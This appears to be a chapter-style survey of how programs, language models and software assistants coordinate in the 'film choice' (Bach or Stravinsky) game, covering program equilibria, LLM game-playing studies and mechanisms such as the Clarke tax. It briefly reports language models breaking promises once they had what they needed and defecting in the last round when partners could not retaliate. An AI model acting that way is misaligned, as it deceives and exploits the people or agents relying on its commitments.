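The programs take longer to find a shared rule when their sets of acceptable rules are larger or overlap less. If one program accepts rules A and B and the other accepts B and C, they match only when both pick B, which happens after an average of three failed attempts. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest favoring the rules that the partner is likely to use.

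In the film choice experiments, coordination failed only when the two programs' sets of accepted rules had no rule in common, because picking again could then never produce a match. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the pair that had scored 0.12 scored 0.91 when the program that had maximised the sum accepted both rules, and 0.69 when its partner accepted both.

### Flexible programs and stubborn partners

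When a program that accepts both rules meets a partner that accepts only one, it follows the partner's rule. The working draft shows this with a procedure in which each program announces the rules it accepts before play, and the programs then choose at random from the rules they share. If they share none, each follows its own favourite.

| | Colin's program accepts both | Colin's program insists on the comedy |
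|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's program accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Ruth's program insists on the romance** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Colin's program is flexible, Ruth does better with a stubborn one, and vice versa. If both programs are stubborn, both designers get nothing. The payoffs have the same order as in Chicken, so the designers face a new conflict over whose program should be flexible. In pure coordination, by contrast, a program loses nothing by accepting every option, because no partner has a reason to take advantage of this flexibility.

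The procedure still helps. In the mixed equilibrium of this new game, each designer chooses a stubborn program one time in three, so both are stubborn only one time in nine. Ruth's expected payoff is 2.67 and Colin's is 1.33, both twice what they would get by randomising over the films directly.

Stastny and colleagues also argue that no design can avoid the trade-off completely. Suppose Ruth's program belongs to an equilibrium in which she and Colin always see the romance, and Colin's to one in which they always see the comedy. When the two programs meet, Ruth can't get more than 2. If she could, she would gain by switching to her program from the one she uses in the comedy equilibrium, which then wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same argument, Colin can't get more than 1.

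To stay within both limits, the programs must spend at least a third of their evenings apart. A program that does better against such a partner must give up its place in an equilibrium, so some other partner can exploit it. These limits are the best case, and programs that punish every departure can end up punishing each other indefinitely.

### Simulations of who gives way

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates the symmetric film choice with three kinds of player. The "AI" learns by trial and error to maximise its average reward. The "learning human" also learns, but judges results against a reference point, such as its recent earnings, and weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains. The "aware human" knows the payoffs and never learns. It assumes the other player will give the best reply to whatever it does, so it always goes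 to its own favourite.

When two aware humans played each other, each insisted on their own film and both got 0 in every round. Against either kind of learner, the aware human got its favourite film, because a learner that keeps getting 0 eventually tries conceding and gets 2. This advantage comes from refusing to adapt, so an AI with the same fixed rule would have it too.

In games without memory, the learning human often conceded to another learner about 90% of the time and insisted the rest, even though insisting almost always earned it nothing. Against a partner that always insists, it gets about 1.8 a round with this mix, and the partner gets about 2.7. Waldner and colleagues suggest that both options looked so much better than its reference point that the difference between them had little effect on its choices.

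When the players could remember the last two rounds, some pairs chose each film about half the time. These frequencies fit both taking turns, which would give each player 2.5, and choosing independently and meeting only half the time, which would give each 1.25. Except in games against its own kind, the learning human never did better than its opponent, though the researchers leave open whether this is a real disadvantage.

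These simulated humans have no sense of fairness. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), real people playing a bargaining game made concessions that reflected fairness norms. The simulations are therefore better evidence about stubborn and adaptive learning rules than about how people would fare against AI.

### What each program has to know

Stastny and colleagues assume that each program has access to the other's rewards. The tit-for-tat program needs this information in training and in play. Without it, the program can't determine whether a partner gains from an unexpected move or which welfare function the partner is maximising. If Ruth's program overestimates how much Colin enjoys romances, it may treat his honest attempt at equality as greed.

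They also assume that designers choose only among impartial rules, which the designers have to list in advance, and that both programs have the same correct model of the world. Two programs with different beliefs about what will happen could share a rule and still disagree.

Learning can replace some of this knowledge. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), agents played repeated games without knowing the payoffs at the start. With the best method, their play in Bach or Stravinsky matched a Nash equilibrium 78.6% of the time in the last rounds, around round 200. But agreeing on either option is an equilibrium, so this result does not show that the agents found a fair one.

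### Making failure less costly

Later work has looked for kinds of flexibility that a stubborn partner cannot exploit. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default plan. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program names a set of better outcomes it would accept, and they choose one from the overlap.

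The set can depend on the partner's code, so Ruth's program can offer a modest compromise only to partners with whom it would otherwise do worse, without giving up a better deal with anyone else. The compromise gives Colin no more than he would get from his least favourite Pareto-optimal outcome. He has no reason to become more stubborn in response, because any efficient agreement would give him at least that much.

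Under these assumptions, each player can secure the payoff of their own least favourite Pareto-optimal outcome. In the film choice with unequal stakes, this is 2 for Ruth and 1 for Colin, which is also the most that two unyielding programs can get, according to Stastny and colleagues' argument. The method can therefore replace a complete breakdown with the best result available to such programs, but it does not guarantee anything better. It also requires readable code, known payoffs and confidence that partners won't punish a willingness to renegotiate.

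*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) leaves the conflict in place but improves its outcomes. Players choose between tokens, such as slips of paper marked "romance" and "comedy", but first they make binding commitments about what each combination of tokens will lead to. The new game has the same strategic structure as the old one, so players should choose as they would have before, but no outcome is worse for anyone and at least one is better.

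If Ruth and Colin can pay each other, the film choice with unequal stakes could become:

| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose romance | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Both choose comedy | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| They choose differently | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |

When both choose the comedy token, they see the romance and Ruth pays Colin 1. Each of Ruth's new payoffs is half the old one plus 2, so she ranks the outcomes, and gambles over them, as she did before. But only Ruth benefits, and they still have to settle on a token. In the symmetric film choice, payments between the two cannot produce this kind of improvement.

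With an outsider's help, Ruth and Colin could commit to seeing a film together whatever tokens they choose. Whenever the tokens differ, they would pay the outsider 5, the full value of the evening. In the mixed equilibrium the tokens differ 52% of the time, so the right to those payments is worth 2.6. If they sell that right to the outsider in advance and split the price, each expects 2.5 instead of 1.2. This works only if they can turn the enjoyment of a film into money.

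Several such improvements are often possible, and players may prefer different ones. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements much more common but also tended to make the choice between them harder to negotiate.

Threats can make failed bargaining worse. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language-model agents respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an equally severe threat against their owner. The threatener can then threaten to burn money instead, and the owner loses nothing if the threatener does so. In 101 scenarios, extra training and a three-step procedure that translated the threat before responding both worked much better than simple instructions.

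Contracts deal with partners who break their promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language models traded help in a board game. Without enforcement, one model kept all of its promises to pay for a partner's help, while another kept 6% and stopped cooperating once it had what it needed. Automatic enforcement solved this problem. It would also hold Ruth and Colin to a rota, but they would have to agree on one first.

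## Language models playing Bach or Stravinsky

The programs in the earlier sections learned by playing one game many thousands of times. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can play a game it has never practised. Researchers describe the rules and payoffs in a text called a prompt, and the model replies with its choice. The film choice has become a standard test of this kind, usually called Battle of the Sexes.

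### GPT-4 and a partner who took turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had models play the game for ten rounds. A player scored 10 points when both chose that player's favourite, 7 when both chose the other player's favourite, and 0 when their choices differed. The options had neutral names, J and F. Before each round, the prompt repeated the rules and listed both players' previous choices and scores. Players who alternate between the two favourites average 8.5 points a round, while players who randomise independently, as in the mixed equilibrium, can expect 4.1.

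The researchers tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models played each other and three simple programs, one of which alternated between the two options, starting with the one its partner preferred. Against this program, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so the two players chose the same option in only five.

| GPT-4's play | Rounds in which they met | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
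|---|---|---|---|
| Always its own favourite | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Taking turns throughout | 10 | 85 | 85 |

GPT-4 would have scored 35 points more by taking turns than it did by sticking to its preferred option. But against a program that always chose its own preferred option, GPT-4 gave way in six rounds out of ten as player 1, though never as player 2.

The failure did not depend on the wording. GPT-4 still chose the same option as its partner only half the time when the options had different letters or appeared in reverse order, or when the payoffs were in dollars or coins instead of points. It also failed to take turns when the prompt described a cooking competition or a joint project. When the payoffs gradually shifted until the other option was better for GPT-4, it switched to that option and stuck to it.

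### Predicting before choosing

Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had failed to notice that its partner was taking turns by asking it to predict the partner's next move. It predicted the pattern correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when they presented the same game as one between two other players.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, treat this as an example of a gap between knowing and doing. They compare it to a player of rock-paper-scissors who correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock and then plays scissors. People rarely do this, so a correct prediction from a person is usually good evidence about how that person will act.

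The comparison may be a little unfair to GPT-4. In the first version of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers limited each of the models' answers to a single token, roughly one short word, so GPT-4 had no space to write down a prediction and work out what followed from it. Its correct predictions show that it could find the pattern when asked, but not that it had found the pattern when it was choosing.

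Social chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to predict its partner's choice before making its own, led GPT-4 to start taking turns in round 5. It chose the same option as its partner in eight of ten rounds, which raised its score from 50 to 71 and its partner's from 35 to 65.

The prompt also made GPT-4 easier to take advantage of. When only one of two copies of GPT-4 predicted first, they met in at least nine rounds out of ten, nearly always at the favourite of the copy that did not predict. Flexible programs had the same problem with stubborn partners in the previous section. When both copies predicted first, they met in every round, but always at player 1's favourite, so player 1 got 100 points and player 2 got 70. These results seem to come from one ten-round game per pairing, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-4 usually plays.

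The evidence is firmer for the prompt's effect on play with people. Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online and told them they would play either a person or an artificial agent. Everyone actually played GPT-4, with or without the request to predict first. In the film choice, people who played the version that predicted first chose the same film as it more often and earned about 0.74 points more per round (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). They were also more likely to believe they had played another person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same request slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no clear difference to people's scores.

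All of these results come from models that developers replaced long ago. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and many later models write out their reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

### What newer models do

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in April 2026. The models played 38 games, including the film choice with the same payoffs of 10 and 7. Affonso also ran a version with the payoffs swapped, so that the first option favoured player 2. A model that always picks the first option would look selfish in one version and generous in the other, so comparing the two reveals the habit. The prompts also labelled the options with random letters and listed them in random order.

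The models' coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with little difference between developers. Affonso concludes that models from different developers are now about equally competent in such games. But each rate combines six games: two versions of the film choice, two versions of the Stag Hunt, one in which players try to find a focal point, and matching pennies. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so good players match only half the time.

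Suppose a model matches its partner in every round of the Stag Hunts and the focal-point game, and in half the rounds of matching pennies. If it plays the film choice as GPT-4 did against the partner who took turns, it also matches in half of those rounds. With the six games weighted equally, its rate would be (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/6 = 0.75, which is near the middle of the range. If it always matched in the film choice, its rate would be 0.92. So the combined rates don't show whether newer models have learned to take turns.

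There is also little evidence about the strongest models, because they are expensive to run. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other five times in every game. The nine leading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against fixed programs, once each. Each leading model therefore played just two games against a program that took turns, one for each version of the payoffs.

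Cooperation varied much more than coordination. Across ten games that included four Prisoner's Dilemmas, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that replaces a model with its successor may therefore get one that cooperates much more or much less. Some of the differences between small and large models may come from the test, because the two groups faced different opponents.

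These rates are a poor guide to the film choice, which has no cooperative move. The difference is clearest in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Players who take turns choosing the film have no such incentive to defect at the end, because a player who breaks the pattern just ends up at a different film from the other. With these payoffs, turn-taking is an equilibrium even when both players know which round is the last, although Akata and colleagues describe it as "not a straightforward equilibrium".

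In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues still summarized the research as finding that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly". Affonso's figures contradict the claim about cooperation for several models. The claim about coordination relies on GPT-4 for the film choice. Developers have released stronger models since Affonso's comparison. The café tests described earlier used some of them, but did not involve conflicting tastes.

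### Prompt language, personality and messages

A model's play can change even when its payoffs stay the same. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) again used payoffs of 10 and 7 over ten rounds, but with prompts in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese. Native speakers corrected the translations. The prompts also gave each player a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality. Both players in a game were copies of the same model, and each combination ran ten times.

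All four models coordinated better as the rounds went on. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated fairly well from the start and almost perfectly by the end. Copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 tended to choose different options in the first round. GPT-4o later coordinated moderately well, while Llama 3.1 still mostly failed to coordinate. These averages measure only whether the two choices matched. Two copies that always chose the first option would get a perfect score, even though one of them would never get its preferred option.

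Selfish personalities sharply reduced coordination and led to low payoffs. A player who cared only about points would not always insist on their preferred option, because 7 points are better than none when the partner won't switch. The models seem to have treated "selfish" as meaning stubborn rather than intent on earning as many points as possible. People might do something similar if asked to play a selfish character.

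All four models coordinated better in French than in the other languages. Mistral Large varied the most between languages. The payoffs were identical in every language, so the words, or what the models had learned from texts in each language, must have affected the choices. If Ruth and Colin each relied on a model, their chance of meeting could depend on whether they wrote to it in French or Arabic.

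The researchers then let the players send messages. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), copies of GPT-4o or of Llama 4 Maverick exchanged one message each before every choice, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In the human experiments described earlier, any communication made it easier to meet. For these models it often did the opposite:

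| Model | Ten rounds without messages | Ten rounds with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination | slight improvement, lower overall |
| Llama 4 Maverick | modest improvement | slight decline |

The effect of messages again depended on their language. Llama 4 did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse with messages in English and Arabic, especially in single-round games. The researchers warn that the results are unstable, partly because they ran only a third as many Bach or Stravinsky games as Prisoner's Dilemmas.

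In repeated games in English, Llama 4's messages averaged more than 650 characters and GPT-4o's more than 500, which is long enough to propose taking turns. Each player may have proposed its own favourite, as in the human experiments with two speakers. Two very accommodating players could also fail to coordinate because each accepted the other's proposal. The averages do not show which of these happened, and the study did not test the arrangement that worked best for people, in which only one player speaks.

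### Meeting at a coloured block

In the games so far, the model reads a list of payoffs and answers with a letter. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ten games played on a screen to test 15 models that can interpret images. In one game, Battle of the Colors, two players move around a grid. Both benefit if they go to the same coloured block, but the colour determines who benefits more.

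Xu and colleagues measured three skills separately: recognising what was in the picture, predicting the other player's next move in 400 recorded situations, and earning rewards. They scored rewards on a scale where 0 is the result of moving at random and 100 is that of an ideal player.

| Model | Recognising the picture | Predicting the next move | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 85% | 62% | 17 |
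| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 60% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86% | 43% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 38% | 1 |
| Random moves | 0% | 27% | 0 |

The two best models correctly predicted their partner's move more than twice as often as chance, but earned at most a third of the ideal reward. This looks like the gap between predicting and acting that GPT-4 showed. But the task also requires a model to plan a route and time its arrival, so a model could settle on a block and still earn a low reward.

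Gemini 2.5 Pro earned twice as much as o3, although it was slightly worse at predicting. According to Xu and colleagues, it was notably willing to join the other player even when the other gained more. As in the film choice, conceding seems better than ending up alone. Both models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how later ones would do.

### Robots with a shared goal

Other language models have coordinated very well without exchanging messages about each disagreement. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (November 2026), Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with an equal number of goals. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the objective was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. A copy of the same language model made each robot's decisions.

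The procedure had four steps:

1. Each copy sees the map and the distances and ranks the goals. The copies exchange these rankings once.
2. If several robots want the same goal, each copy separately names the robot that should have it.
3. If all name the same robot, it takes the goal and the others move on to their next choice.
4. If they disagree, they wait one step and try again. If they still disagree, a random draw decides.

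Seven fairly small models handled a total of 8,511 conflicts, most of which involved two robots. With five of the models, the robots agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time, and with the best, Gemma 4 12B, they agreed 99% of the time. With the other two, both versions of Llama 3, they agreed 71% and 61% of the time. Two robots that each named one of the pair at random would agree half the time.

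Agreement also helped the team. For all seven models, teams finished faster on average when the models decided who got the goal than when a rule always gave it to the lowest-numbered robot. Teams took about 13.8 steps with the two Gemma models, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment.

### Conflicting interests or an easier task?

One obvious difference from the film choice is that all the robots share the same payoff. Sinishaw and colleagues illustrate a conflict with two robots that both want goal G, while goal H is also free:

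| | Steps for robot 1 | Steps for robot 2 | Steps until both arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes G | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Robot 2 takes G | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The team cares only about the last column, so both copies have the same reason to name robot 2. They can choose by comparing 8 with 5, without considering fairness. Both films give the same total, so this comparison can't settle the film choice.

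The task also makes agreement easier for reasons unrelated to shared interests. Both copies are the same model with its randomness turned off, and the prompt includes this fact. They receive the same description except for a line that identifies the robot each one controls. Two copies that ignored this line would agree every time, even if they chose badly. The models also gave a brief justification with each answer, whereas GPT-4 had to reply with a single token.

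Being identical helps the copies coordinate only when their interests align. If each copy chooses what is best for its own score, both give the same answer in the robot task, because the score is shared. In the film choice, the same rule leads Ruth's copy to choose the romance and Colin's the comedy. More elaborate reasoning also leads to different choices, as Ruth and Colin found when each tried to work out who should give in.

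Agents with conflicting interests can still agree. When both copies of GPT-4 predicted the other's choice before making their own, they chose the same film in every round, even though the payoffs had not changed. The conflict still affected who benefited, because player 1 got its favourite every time. By contrast, two of the robot models often disagreed although their interests were identical.

Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each contributes. A direct test would keep the robots and the prompts but have each copy minimise only its own robot's steps. In the example, both robots would want G for themselves, which would save robot 1 two steps and robot 2 four. If the penalties for disagreeing stayed the same, this would be a film choice with unequal stakes. If agreement stayed above 90%, the design of the task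 would be the main reason for the robots' success.

### What can a payoff in a prompt show?

When a learning program collects berries or coins, its rewards shape its behaviour during training. The points in a language model's prompt have no such effect and only describe what a player in its position is supposed to want. If GPT-4 was offered 10 points and then passed up 35, it played its role badly, but it did not act against a preference of its own.

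These games therefore measure how a model acts on interests that someone describes to it, which is consistent with the large effect of a single word such as "selfish". They are less informative about what models would do without such a description. They remain relevant to models that act for people, because those models also have to work from a description of someone else's interests.

A second difficulty is that the game is famous. When Buscemi and colleagues asked their models about well-known games, the models correctly described the rules, the best strategies and what the games are supposed to show about people. The researchers then disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as a story about plane crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with consequences such as starvation in place of numbers. The models cooperated about as much as before and, when asked, identified the story as a Prisoner's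 Dilemma. The researchers did not try this with the film choice, but models that recognise a disguised Prisoner's Dilemma may well recognise a disguised film choice too.

Akata and colleagues, both studies by Buscemi and colleagues, and Affonso all used payoffs of 10 and 7. The training data of a model trained after 2023 may include reports that people take turns in this exact game and that GPT-4 did not. If such a model takes turns, it may be repeating those reports.

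Recall can be useful here. People also take turns partly because they learned to as children. If Ruth's model and Colin's model both recall that taking turns is the usual solution, they will meet more often, and it makes no difference to Ruth and Colin where the idea came from. Recall becomes a problem when the situation differs from the textbook version. van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar case with a well-known test of whether children understand that someone else can have a false belief about where an object is. Early models passed the test but often failed after small changes to the story, such as making the cupboard doors transparent.

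A partner with a less familiar pattern would help to show whether a model is recalling a known pattern or responding to its partner's choices. Suppose the partner repeatedly chooses the romance twice and then the comedy once. A model that alternates, starting with the romance, would match this partner in three rounds out of every six. A model that tracks its partner's choices could soon match it every time. Unequal stakes would make the test harder still, because strict alternation is then only one of several defensible answers. Such tests would also have to record how often each player got their favourite.

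## Assistants choosing for people whose tastes are private

In the language-model experiments, researchers wrote the payoffs into the prompt. A software assistant that picks one film for several users isn't given their payoffs, so it has to ask them what they want, and a user may get a film they like more by giving a false answer.

Suppose Ann and Ben share an assistant that asks them to rate two films from 0 to 10 and picks the film with the higher total. These are their true values:

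| | Romance | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |

With honest ratings, the comedy wins. But Ann slightly prefers the romance, and if she reports 10 for the romance and 0 for the comedy, the romance wins by 14 to 8. She gains 1 and Ben loses 4. Ben can exaggerate too, by reporting 0 for the romance and 10 for the comedy. Both films then total 10, and the assistant might as well toss a coin. Neither user has a reason to go back to honest ratings, because a more extreme report never makes a user's favourite less likely to win.

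The ratings now show only which film each person prefers, not that the choice matters more to Ben. Putting each person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 would remove the incentive to exaggerate but lose the same information.

### Paying for a changed decision

Economists have a remedy called the pivotal payment, or Clarke tax. Anyone whose report changes the choice pays an amount equal to the loss that the change causes the others, calculated from the others' reports. Suppose Ann's and Ben's values are in pounds and Ben reports honestly.

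| Ann reports | Film | Worth to Ann | Ann pays | Ann's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | comedy | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 and 0 | romance | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If only Ben's report counted, the comedy would be chosen. Ann's lie changes the choice to the romance, which is worth £4 less to Ben, so she pays £4 for a film that is worth only £1 more to her.

If Ann pays for any loss to Ben, she can't do better by lying, whatever he reports. Her result is her own value for the chosen film, plus Ben's reported value for it, minus his reported value for his favourite. She can't affect the last number, and the assistant maximises the sum of the first two when she reports honestly.

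Ben has to pay even though he is honest. Ann's report alone would select the romance, but Ben's report changes the choice to the comedy, which is worth 1 less to her. He therefore pays £1 and ends up with 7, instead of the 4 he would get from the romance. The money can't go to Ann, because she would then have a reason to overstate her loss. If she rated the romance at 8, the comedy would still win by 13 to 12, but Ben's payment would rise to £3.

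Friends can also cheat together. Suppose a third user is Ann's friend and has the same tastes. If everyone reports honestly, the comedy wins by 18 to 16. But if the two friends each report 10 for the romance and 0 for the comedy, the romance wins by 24 to 8. Neither friend pays anything, because removing just one friend's report would still leave the romance ahead by 14 to 8.

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed the tax as a way for software agents to reach agreement without negotiating. A follow-up paper, *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents*, lists two drawbacks: agents have to reveal their preferences, and somebody has to count the votes centrally.

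The payment also depends on money as a common scale. Each user only has to value the films in pounds, so the payment can make honesty worthwhile without anyone judging whether Ann or Ben enjoys films more. But calling the winning film the best for the group assumes that a pound is worth the same to both of them. If Ann were rich enough to pay five times as much for the same enjoyment, her values would be £30 and £25, and the romance would win by £34 to £33.

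An auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid follows the same principle, since the winner pays what the item was worth to the runner-up. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two Llama models. Each auction had three bidders, with prompts that set the item's value to them at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every time. As that bidder, Llama 4 Scout always bid 90, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100.

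These errors did no harm, because any bid above the runner-up's wins at the same price. They show that an assistant may misreport a value even when it has nothing to gain. But both models are small, and the researchers supplied the values rather than getting them from people who wanted something.

### A budget of strong preferences

People who often choose films together can keep their reports of their tastes honest without using money. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposed giving each person a fixed budget of reports to spread over many decisions.

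Suppose Ann always prefers the romance and Ben the comedy, but how strongly they feel varies. Each values seeing their favourite at 2 on half of the evenings and at 1 on the other half, and always values the other film at 0. Each may mark half of the evenings as strong. If only one of them marks an evening, the assistant picks that person's film. Otherwise it tosses a coin.

If both mark honestly, Ann sees the romance on three-quarters of the evenings she marks and a quarter of those she doesn't. Moving a mark from a strong evening, when the romance is worth 2 to her, to a weak one, when it is worth 1, loses her an average of 1 and gains her 0.5, so lying leaves her worse off. Each of them averages 0.875 an evening, compared with 0.75 if they always tossed a coin.

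The budget doesn't require comparing one person's preferences with another's, because Ann only compares her own evenings with each other. Jackson and Sonnenschein describe the question each person is asked as "Which decision do you care more about?" For the same reason, the marks can't show who cares more about films overall. If Ann hardly minded what she saw on any evening, she would still get as many marks as Ben.

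Nor does the budget settle what is fair. A rule that gave every tie to Ann would produce the same total as the coin, so somebody still has to choose between them. Jackson and Sonnenschein start with a rule that is already Pareto-optimal on average and prove that, with enough decisions, budgeted reports come close to its results. This requires several conditions:

- There have to be many decisions. If Ann has three strong evenings out of four, she has to leave one of them unmarked. In this example, the average share of false reports is 19% over four evenings, 10% over 16 and 5.5% over 52. In general it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions.
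- Tastes have to vary independently. How Ann feels tonight can't depend on how she felt last week or on how Ben feels.
- The assistant has to know how often each person feels strongly. If Ann does so on one evening in ten, a budget of one in two forces her to exaggerate.
- The values of separate evenings have to add up, so a third comedy in a row has to be as enjoyable as the first.
- If the evenings come one after another, people have to care about later ones almost as much as about tonight.

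*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the theorem by loosening a limit on false reports, but the share of false reports still falls towards zero.

The budget protects better than the pivotal payment against friends who cheat together. With three or more users, the procedure checks a group's reports for joint patterns that would be unlikely if their tastes were independent, and replaces suspicious reports with random ones. But the budget can't help Ann and Ben if they are choosing a film only once, because they have no other evening to give up in exchange.

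### Assistants that vote or negotiate

Users can tell an assistant built on a language model what they want in ordinary language. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each party its own agent. When a traveller asks for a trip, for example, agents would represent the traveller, local businesses and residents. Each agent would rank the options, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. Possible rules include Borda, which gives options points for their position in each ranking, and Kemeny, which looks for the ranking closest overall to those of the agents. Others, such as Copeland and Ranked Pairs, compare options two at a time.

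Rankings leave out strength of preference. If Ann ranks a romance first, a thriller second and a comedy third, and Ben ranks them the other way round, the standard version of each rule gives a three-way tie. This happens even if both would enjoy the thriller almost as much as their favourite.

People can also gain by lying about their rankings. Suppose Cara prefers the romance, then the thriller, then the comedy, while Dev prefers the thriller, then the romance, then the comedy. The Borda count gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so the romance and the thriller tie at 3. If Cara lies and puts the thriller last, the romance wins by 3 to 2. If Dev also lies and puts the romance last, all three films get 2 points, and a random draw may select the comedy, which both like least.

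Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Albayaydh and Zhao cite, no reasonable voting rule for three or more options can rule out such lies in every case unless one person dictates the result. Forster and colleagues would hide each agent's preferences from the others, which makes a useful lie harder to find. But Cara could still guess that the thriller was the romance's main rival.

*Fair Agents* presents a design but does not yet test it on real or invented preferences. It lists data that could be used to test it, including real loan records, real restaurant reviews and invented travel requests. It also cites an earlier comparison in which mediation by a language model tended to favour marginalised groups, while combining scores by formula tended to raise the overall total. Choosing between talking and voting may therefore also mean choosing between fairness rules.

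Agents that negotiate can look for an option that nobody listed. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model called Qwen3-14B to do this by talking to a copy of itself:

1. The two copies get one of 1,100 invented dilemmas and a pair of opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise cost and one that wants to maximise quality.
2. They talk for up to seven rounds, until another model, GPT-4o-mini, judges that they have agreed on a concrete plan.
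3. One copy writes up the result. GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5 on how well it promotes knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, a combination that the researchers call Collective Agency.
4. Training makes dialogue that leads to high scores more likely. A negotiation that ends without agreement scores 0.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 then judged which model had better resolved each of 100 new conflicts. With some randomness in the replies, it chose the trained model over the original in 63% of the comparisons where its verdict did not depend on the order of the answers. A version trained on the same goals without negotiation won 42% against the original.

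In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a crime that someone else is in prison for. One persona values confidentiality and the other values justice. The trained model suggested guiding the client to confess voluntarily, which would satisfy both personas, much as two people who want to see different films might find a third they both enjoy. If the client refuses, the conflict returns.

We can learn little about private tastes from these results. Language models invented the dilemmas and personas and judged the outcomes, so the experiments involved no real person's preferences. The researchers did not measure how well each side achieved its aims, and they acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. Both copies also had instructions to pursue the shared goal and consider the other's aims, which made them more accommodating than many real negotiators.

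Albayaydh and Zhao could measure what each side gained because they assigned the values themselves. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. A unit of A was worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and a unit of B was worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If each agent takes all of the good it values more, the total value is 400. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75% of the maximum.

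| Successful negotiations | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with automatic checks | 78% | 83% |

In free conversation, the agents did about as well as an equal split would have. They mostly missed trades like letting Ruth choose the film and Colin the restaurant. The fixed format helped the larger model, though the values were again assigned. In a harder task with three agents, only one of 24 attempts succeeded, partly because of a faulty design.

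Experiments with people can also replace their tastes with assigned values. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants traded coloured chips and could get help from an AI advisor, coach or delegate. They kept what they earned above the initial value of their chips, so their gains depended on the assigned values. Other work leaves out the problem of learning what people want. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates a mediator that proposes compromise texts, and assumes the mediator already knows everyone's ideal text.

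### Better rules, or agents that care?

Pivotal payments and budgets are meant to work even if everyone is selfish. Developers could also build assistants that care about other assistants' users as well as their own. Researchers disagree about which approach is more reliable, and most of their evidence comes from social dilemmas.

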